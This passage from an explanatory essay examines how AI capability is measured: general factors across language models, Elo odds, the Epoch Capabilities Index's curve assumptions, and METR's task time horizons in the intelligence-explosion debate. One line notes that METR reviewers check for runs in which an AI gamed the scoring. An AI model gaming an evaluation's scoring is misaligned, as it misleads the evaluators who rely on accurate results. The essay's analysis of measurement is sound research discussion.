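| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | None overall, but hints of one in recent models |

The factor in the last three studies is stronger than g is in people, partly because of how the models were tested. Models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, which makes their scores more reliable. Ilić and Gignac also included no tests of spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce higher correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that many popular tests measure the same thing.

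Models are also an unusual population, because their developers train them on overlapping text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known tests. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which would produce a general factor even if scores on different tests were uncorrelated among models released at the same time. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the main factor still explained 77% of the variation.

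The factor may be weakening as models specialise. In a separate analysis of four tests, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. But if specialisation continued, the order of more pairs of models would depend on the weights, as it does for A and B.

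For now, the evidence supports a rough ranking of language models on the usual tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, relies on correlations between test scores to summarise many tests in one number. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor they found reflects intelligence or only accumulated achievement, a question close to Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill.

### People and models on the same line

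A strong factor among models and another among people would not put models and people on one scale, because a factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, not how that group compares with another. The table shows three invented models and three invented people.

| | Knowledge | Learning from experience | Equal weights | 90% knowledge, 10% learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 5 | 32.5 | 54.5 |
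| Model 2 | 75 | 10 | 42.5 | 68.5 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 15 | 52.5 | 82.5 |
| Person 1 | 30 | 80 | 55 | 35 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 85 | 62.5 | 44.5 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 54 |

Among the people, and separately among the models, the two abilities are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences within each group and everyone would agree on the order. But every person scores higher than every model if the abilities are weighted equally, and the reverse is true if knowledge gets 90% of the weight.

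AI can therefore have both a strong general factor and a very uneven profile by human standards. The factor means that a model that is better than its rivals at one thing is usually better at others, but its abilities can still be in very different proportions from a human's. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Biologists have also found general factors in dogs and orangutans, but that doesn't mean these animals can be placed on the human IQ scale.

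One can rank a person and a model on a list of tasks by giving each task a weight. But the claim that AI has passed "the human level" of general intelligence is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and, if the AI is worse than people at any of them, the weights.

### Ranking research ability instead

People who expect an explosion can reasonably reply that the self-improvement loop needs AI to get better at AI research, whether or not the same AI can follow a film or keep time to music. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without people, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. Chalmers similarly restated his argument in terms of the ability to create better systems.

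Research ability is also easier to rank than general intelligence. An evaluator can give two AI systems and a team of people the same compute and one month each, and see which improves the software most. The result would rank people and machines together without any theory of intelligence.

This reply supports a narrower conclusion than Good's, however. His was about a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and growth in research ability alone doesn't lead there. His conclusion needs a separate argument that better AI researchers would build systems that are better at everything else. That is hardest to show for work like diplomacy, where a computer can't check the results.

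Trends in general test scores are limited evidence of skill at research. So far, models that do better on one test have usually done better on others, so a high general score is some reason to expect research skill. But that pattern could break down if companies started to train systems specifically for research.

A smaller version of the weighting problem remains, because research itself requires a mixture of abilities. If system A writes code faster and system B chooses better experiments, A may do better when compute is plentiful and B when it is scarce. A system that cannot store long-term memories might win a month-long contest but lose a year-long one. Evaluators would therefore have to test AI researchers under the conditions of an explosion, including the available compute and the length of projects.

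## Can anyone say how much more intelligent one system is than another?

A research contest could show which of two AI systems is the better researcher, but not how much better it is. Most claims about an intelligence explosion depend on how much. If each of four successive systems beats the one before, that ranking fits steady progress (1, 2, 3, 4), exponential growth (1, 2, 4, 8) and progress that is levelling off (1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875) equally well.

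### Elo and the odds of winning

Chess is one of the easiest skills to measure, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it. The standard method, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives each player a strength. One player's odds of beating another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with strength 3 has 3 to 1 odds of beating a player with strength 1. Strength is a ratio scale, because zero means always losing and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent.

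An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, rescaled to resemble an older system of chess ratings. Equal Elo leads therefore mean equal odds:

| Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, warns that a player with an Elo rating of 1600 is not twice as strong as one rated 800. In the Bradley–Terry model, the first player is 100 times as strong. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year also increases its odds against a fixed opponent by 78% a year. Its rating rises linearly while its odds rise exponentially, so even perfect data would not show whether to call its progress linear or exponential.

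Odds of winning are a poor guide to skill at the top. In an August 2026 essay arguing that AI capability has no good vertical axis to plot it on, Gregory Lewis points out that the best chess programs never lose to people. Their odds against a person might be thousands to one or infinite, but few people would say they play chess infinitely better. Much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. Against each other, they draw so often that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions, and it is debatable whether the results still measure skill at ordinary chess.

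Outside games, winning is much less closely linked to ability. Suppose two students score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The better student scored two marks more, or 50% more. If we treat each question as an opponent, this student's odds of winning are 3 to 2 and the other's are 2 to 3, so the ratio of their odds is 2.25. All three figures are correct, but none measures how much better the student is at mathematics.

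### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies similar mathematics to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI systems. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

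Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which sets abstract puzzles:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

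Researchers see only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results connect A to C.

These links are fairly thin. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. A good test for people, by comparison, might have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

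The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it previously put GPT-5 at 2.7, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more serious question is whether two 10-point gaps are equal, which depends on the curve.

### The curve sets the size of each gap

On the logistic curve for a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. Going from 27% to 50% is therefore a gain of one unit, and going from 27% to 88% is a gain of three.

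Other curves give different gaps. In the next table, going from 27% to 50% always counts as one unit.

| Assumed curve | 50% to 88% | 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Bell curve (cumulative normal) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Logistic | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Curve with very long tails (Cauchy) | 2.9 | 15 |

The scores are in the same order in every row, but the last ten percentage points span less than half a unit on a straight line and about 15 units on the long-tailed curve. The curves differ most near 0 and 100%, where benchmarks provide the least information.

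The index as a whole is less sensitive than this, because most models have middling scores on some benchmarks, where the curves roughly agree. Lewis accepts that replacing the logistic with another reasonable curve would mostly change details, such as the gap between two neighbouring models. He also finds that ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

That correlation is less reassuring than it sounds, because a ranking is a poor measure of how fast systems improve. One large upgrade would raise the top rank by one place, but a company that released the same improvement as a hundred small upgrades would raise it by a hundred.

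A more doubtful assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. If so, going from 50% to 73% is the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark tests chess, science or coding. Lewis sees little reason to expect this, and says some benchmarks fit an S-shaped curve better than others. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the models' ranking. One could then choose curves that made the same history look like acceleration or a slowdown.

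### Does ability come in units at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a similar objection to mental testing long before language models existed. He argued that psychologists build their statistical models as if mental abilities were quantities, without testing whether they are.

IQ test-makers traditionally rank people by their raw scores and then assign IQs so that the results follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, and someone who does better than 98% gets about 130. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points because the test-makers chose the bell curve, not because they found that the two steps were equal increases in intelligence.

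The closest human counterpart to the ECI is an attempt to join tests for children of different ages into a single scale. Lewis says that the joining method can stretch or shrink the scale with age, so the same children may appear to learn faster or slower as they grow up. There is little evidence about which method is right.

Length doesn't have this problem, because we can lay two rods end to end and see that their lengths add up. Nobody can lay two abilities end to end. But Stanford AIMS Lab describes another way to test for an interval scale, called additive conjoint measurement, which uses only the order of the results. Suppose three systems take three tests:

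| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| System B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| System C | 60% | 65% | 90% |

C beats B and B beats A on every test, so the ranking is perfect. Now suppose that a higher score always means a higher total of two numbers, the system's ability and the test's easiness. Two comparisons then tell us something about those numbers:

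- A scores more on the medium test (40%) than B does on the hard test (30%). So A + medium is greater than B + hard.
- B scores more on the easy test (70%) than C does on the medium test (65%). So B + easy is greater than C + medium.

If we add these inequalities together, B and medium cancel out, so A + easy must be greater than C + hard. But A scores only 50% on the easy test, and C scores 60% on the hard one. No set of abilities and levels of easiness can produce this table, whatever curve converts them into scores, so the systems have no common interval scale even though their order is clear.

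AI makes this check practical. The check requires knowing the probability that a test-taker answers a given question correctly, which is hard to measure in people because they remember the question the second time. An AI system that keeps no memory between attempts can answer the same question thousands of times. The standard error of the estimated probability is at most five percentage points with 100 attempts and half a point with 10,000. Researchers could therefore use AI systems to test the assumption that Michell complained psychologists had made about people without testing it.

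The ECI does not automatically pass this test. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that when items have different slopes, the scale is an interval scale only because the modellers stipulate that it is. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, so the effect of a point on the odds depends on the benchmark.

However, this could be a side effect of treating each benchmark as a single item. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions will have a shallow slope overall, even if all its questions have the same slope individually. A fair check would use individual questions.

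Researchers could force a pass by deleting enough of the questions that prevent one. Even without such deletions, a pass would show only that the questions measure some quantity, which might be how many of the answers a system had memorised.

### From a score to what people care about

Lewis's main argument is that a measurement depends on two links, one from the score to the trait the test is meant to measure, and another from that trait to what people care about. If we only want a ranking, both links can be weak, because a positive correlation is enough to make the higher scorer probably better. If we want to know how much better, both links must be almost exact.

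We can easily say how much faster one runner is than another. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. We can't compare footballers' ability this way. Sprinting speed has a ratio scale and helps a footballer, but a player who runs 5% faster isn't 5% better. The gap between a great player and an ordinary professional is also small if we measure running and kicking, but enormous if we count championships.

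So even a perfect interval scale of benchmark performance would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another. Equal gaps on the scale would mean equal changes in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which Lewis calls "the right ruler for the wrong thing". Dropping the strict assumptions and trying to measure ability more broadly would produce only a ranking. Lewis thinks the ECI falls between these extremes and has some of the problems of both.

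Measuring in natural units, such as seconds, isn't enough to tell us how much more intelligent one system is than another. Reaction time is a ratio scale, and people who react faster tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests, but reacting twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as intelligent. Similarly, a company can make a language model answer twice as fast by running it on more chips, without making it any more intelligent. How well a model predicts text, how long a task it can complete and how much money it earns also have natural units, but we still need an argument that links each of them to capability.

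This is a strong argument against inferring the shape of progress in general intelligence from a graph. It is weaker when people care about something close to what the test measures. For example, a software company that wants to know how many bugs an AI can fix doesn't need a theory of intelligence to interpret a count of fixed bugs.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The dispute matters most for interpreting an apparent acceleration in late 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared that September. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The statistician who took over the index in May 2026 wrote in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that the evidence for acceleration was now "pretty conclusive".

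The comparison would be the same if Epoch AI moved the zero or changed the size of every point by the same factor, but it depends on a point representing the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The acceleration would disappear if a point at the upper end represented only about 43% as much progress as a point lower down.

Lewis suspects that some of the acceleration is an artefact of the tests. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the systems they measure. Many new benchmarks have appeared since 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models do best. If the index gradually became more of a reasoning test, faster progress in reasoning would look like faster progress overall.

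Lewis offers some evidence for this. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls the slopes together. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration when analyzed alone. A group of mathematics benchmarks and time horizons both showed acceleration, but Lewis argues that those measures may contain the same distortion.

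This evidence fits Lewis's explanation, but he calls it far from conclusive. He guesses that the acceleration would still appear with a different common curve, and he expects it to weaken only slightly if each model's score came only from benchmarks older than the model. He also accepts that reasoning may really become more important at higher levels of capability, in which case it was right to change the tests.

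Faster progress in reasoning would matter for an intelligence explosion even if other abilities had not sped up, because AI research relies heavily on mathematics and code. But the acceleration began with a new kind of model, and even if all of it is real, it doesn't show that AI was doing the research that caused it.

The choice of tests can also change the ranking of leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, six points above its software score, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the field-specific scores mostly keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's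 capability from benchmarks in one field.

### Epoch AI's defence, and its new method

Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but it doesn't claim that other measures rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a sevenfold yearly increase in time horizon, so a straight ECI graph is consistent with a steep time-horizon graph.

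Lewis replies that asking whether two ECI gaps are equally impressive is like asking whether two IQ gaps are. But he thinks people can often rank gaps they cannot measure. For instance, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and most people would agree that the second gap is much larger. Epoch AI could test its claim by showing experts what pairs of models can do, without their scores, and asking which improvement is bigger. Consistent answers that matched the ECI would support the claim, at least as a description of expert judgement.

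The ECI also has a practical advantage over the alternatives because it lets researchers compare models across many benchmarks and several years, while models eventually reach nearly full marks on any single benchmark. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, calls it "just an early attempt".

In November 2026 Epoch AI began calculating the index with Bayesian statistics. The calculation first treats every capability within a very wide range as equally likely, then uses the benchmark scores to work out which values are plausible. Epoch AI publishes the average of these values and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability, if the formula is right. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

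Epoch AI's ranges for two early reasoning models show why it is easier to tell which system is more capable than to tell by how much. OpenAI's o1-mini has an ECI of about 137, with a range of 133 to 138, and the larger o1 has an ECI of about 143, with a range of 141 to 144. The ranges don't overlap, so o1 is very probably more capable. But within these ranges, the gap could be as small as 3 points or as large as 11.

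The Bayesian method's ranges assume that the logistic formula is correct, so they don't settle the argument about the curve. On that curve a model never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9%. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% would put a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99.99% would put it about 44 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for depending on the value chosen for a perfect score.

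The problem is worst for the strongest models, since they are the most likely to get nearly full marks. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example from a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, gives an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4.

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record, at 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this score is above the trend reasoning models followed before GPT-6 Astra. This may indicate a second acceleration, but one record is weak evidence in a range that some benchmarks can no longer measure precisely.

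### What survives a change of scale?

A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so it turns exponential growth into linear growth. Taking the logarithm twice can make even some super-exponential growth linear. For example, the base-2 logarithms of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the logarithms of those are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

If a quantity has a singularity, meaning that it passes every finite level before a certain date, then its logarithm has one at the same date, and taking further logarithms does not change this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Growth that is singular on one measure is therefore singular on any similar measure, at the same date.

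A measure that has a maximum is not similar to one that doesn't. Suppose a system's success rate on some set of tasks rises steadily from 0 to 100% over a year:

| Time left | Success rate | Average tasks per failure | Base-10 logarithm of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 50% | 2 | 0.3 |
| A tenth of a year | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| A hundredth of a year | 99% | 100 | 2 |
| A thousandth of a year | 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
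| None | 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

Tasks per failure, a simple version of what engineers call the mean time between failures, becomes infinite when the success rate reaches 100%. This shows only that the system has stopped making mistakes on the tasks tested. It may still be slow, or unable to do anything harder.

Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, in which one quantity became infinite at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates, while the infinity at the centre remained in any coordinates. Anyone who predicts a singularity in AI should therefore say whether the quantity could become infinite simply because a system got full marks. The same doubt applies to time horizons.

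The next table shows which claims would remain true if someone replaced a measure with its logarithm.

| Claim | Survives taking the logarithm? |
|---|---|
| The new system is better than the old one | Yes |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
| Progress is speeding up | Not always |
| Growth is super-exponential | Not always |
| Growth reaches infinity on a certain date | Yes, but it can fail on a scale with a maximum |
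| An AI will complete a named research project by a certain date | Yes, because it uses no scale of capability |

The claim about infinity is robust but hard to use, because nobody has observed the far end of the curve. The claim about a named project is easier to check. A series of such projects can show how fast AI is reaching particular goals, but it can't measure acceleration neutrally, because whoever chooses the projects also decides how far apart they are.

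### Could AI have a thermometer?

Measuring temperature once posed similar problems. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another, and early instruments could put temperatures in order, but nobody knew whether equal steps on a thermometer were equal differences in temperature. Suppose we mark a mercury thermometer and a water thermometer with 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point. When the mercury is halfway between the marks, the water has risen only about a quarter of the way. Water also shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees Celsius, so in that range the water thermometer puts temperatures in the wrong order.

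Scientists solved this problem by improving their instruments and theories together, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature*. They used freezing and boiling points as fixed marks and compared thermometers to find the worst ones. In the nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular liquid. His definition gave "twice as hot" a physical meaning, because an ideal engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins takes in twice as much heat as it gives out, whatever it is made of.

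Lewis thinks AI might follow the same course but doesn't expect it to be easy. AI has some advantages as a subject of study, since researchers can reset a system, test it endlessly without tiring it, and remove parts of it to see what changes. The scaling laws that relate computing power to how well a model predicts text are also unusually regular. But AI has few fixed marks like the freezing point of water. Most common thermometer liquids expand roughly in line with one another, while different measures of AI progress follow curves with entirely different shapes. People also disagree much more about which AI systems are impressive than about which objects are hot.

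Effective compute may be the nearest thing to Kelvin's theory. It measures a better algorithm by how much computing power it saves, which gives a ratio scale of resources. It would become a scale of capability only if we had a theory of what doubling effective compute allows a system to do, and that theory held across tasks and kinds of AI.

For the debate about an explosion, it would be enough to have a more modest scale that measured research ability, with each extra point multiplying the speed of AI research by the same factor at every level and in every laboratory. Equal gaps would then mean equal proportional speedups, which researchers could check. The ECI doesn't appear to be such a scale, since Cunningham and colleagues think each extra point now adds more to research than earlier points did. To build one, companies would have to measure how much their AI systems speed up research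 and find a rule that still held for the next generation of systems.

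## What does the exponential trend in task length show?

The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, because hours of work are easier to understand than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. The time horizon of the best public systems rose from about four minutes in early 2023 to 27 hours in late 2026.

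Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share METR's graph often imply or state outright that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph is good evidence for a narrower claim, that AI is progressing very fast on well-defined software tasks.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took people from about a second to about 16 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the paper, includes an eight-hour task to speed up a Python program by running it on graphics chips.

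METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets from tasks to horizons:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can. It discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
2. Each AI attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI gamed the scoring.
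3. For each AI, a computer fits an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and σ is the same logistic function that Epoch AI uses. The slope, α, sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the difference between the logs is zero, so P is 50%.

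Suppose an AI has a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.7, using natural logs. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so α(log h − log t) has to equal log 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.7 gives a difference between the logs of 1.98, which means that h is about 7.2 times t. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1.4 hours. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
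|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 90% |
| 1.4 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 72 hours | 20% |

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 2.5 hours.

A single curve has to fit each AI's results on both short and long tasks, so better results on short tasks can perversely lower the AI's 50% horizon. Gregory Lewis, in the essay on vertical axes discussed earlier, edited the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed. Its 50% horizon fell by about a quarter, because the curve became steeper to fit the improved results and so crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

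Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, explains in a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limits that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, for the reason just given, and that METR can't measure a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score 99%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

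A 10-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems usually finish several times faster. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

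The 50% figure is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length determines which of these tasks it can do.

### How the trend has changed

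In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading system, had a horizon of just under an hour. METR suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, perhaps to a doubling every four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability, the ability to adapt to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

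METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to game or badly scored.

| | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks on which METR timed people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the original estimates for the earliest systems |
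| Doubling time since 2023 (95% range) | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (95% range) | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |

Both columns end with systems from late 2025, so progress appeared faster in the second column mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and therefore a slightly different trend. The change indicates how much the estimated growth rate depends on which tasks evaluators choose.

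The January tasks were adequate for only a few months. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR began labelling measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR released its next version on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public systems reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks than before and more open-ended work that tests judgement.

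A doubling every 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the trend METR first announced, but it isn't evidence of a further acceleration during 2026, because the January tasks had already given a shorter doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months) for systems released since 2024. METR's estimates have usually been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 14 to 54 hours.

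### Few long tasks, timed by few people

The uncertainty is greatest for the longest tasks, which are the focus of the current debate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR usually had about four human attempts per task, and that it relied on experts' estimates for the 29% of its 228 tasks that had no valid timing. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it relied on estimates for 26.

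Better data would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 existing software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With so few hard tasks left, one or two results can move an estimate by hours. Kwa wrote of having "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

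METR's task times also depend on who was timed. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they came to each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. METR therefore expects its times to be longer than an expert would need for similar work in a familiar job. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as these outsiders at tasks drawn from maintaining METR's code, so a "27-hour task" might take an insider an afternoon.

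METR's average also leaves out failed attempts, even though someone who gives up on a task after eight hours would have needed longer than that to finish it. Kwa defends the omission by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors like these affect the growth rate much less. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every AI's horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

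An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks but its 16-hour tasks really take eight hours. An apparent rise from one hour to 16 would then be three doublings instead of four, and a doubling time of four months would really be more than five. This could happen if METR misjudged the length of the long tasks it never timed, or if more able people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR.

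Kwa answers that METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even this kind of error would not change the long-run doubling time much. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one of the faster trend since 2024, which depends much more on the long tasks. Kwa acknowledges this and credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

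### Is every doubling the same size?

On METR's usual graph, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two increases are equally hard for AI. They used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared this with how long the task took people.

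Over most of the range, each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds about the same amount of difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, difficulty barely increases. An AI therefore needs only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve was better than METR's method at predicting success on tasks left out of the fit, by all twelve measures they used. The corrections mostly affect systems from the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% ranges. For the strongest systems, the old and new estimates are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

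Besides corrected horizons, their method gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores match the horizons METR published almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which smooths out the flat stretch. So METR's graph, drawn on its usual logarithmic axis, may measure AI's ability at software tasks better than it measures the length of the tasks AI can do.

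The steady relationship might not continue. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new tasks that take days or weeks should follow it, and another flat stretch would make the horizon rise sharply even if the AI improved little.

Lewis asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later. On that assumption, the 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain was a more believable 1.3, or between five and six months' progress at the pace METR had estimated in January.

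This example relies on two uncertain estimates, but any exponential curve that doubles between releases would lead to the same absurd conclusion. Adding a constant or changing the units, say from minutes to days, would not avoid it. One has to accept that hours and capability are not proportional.

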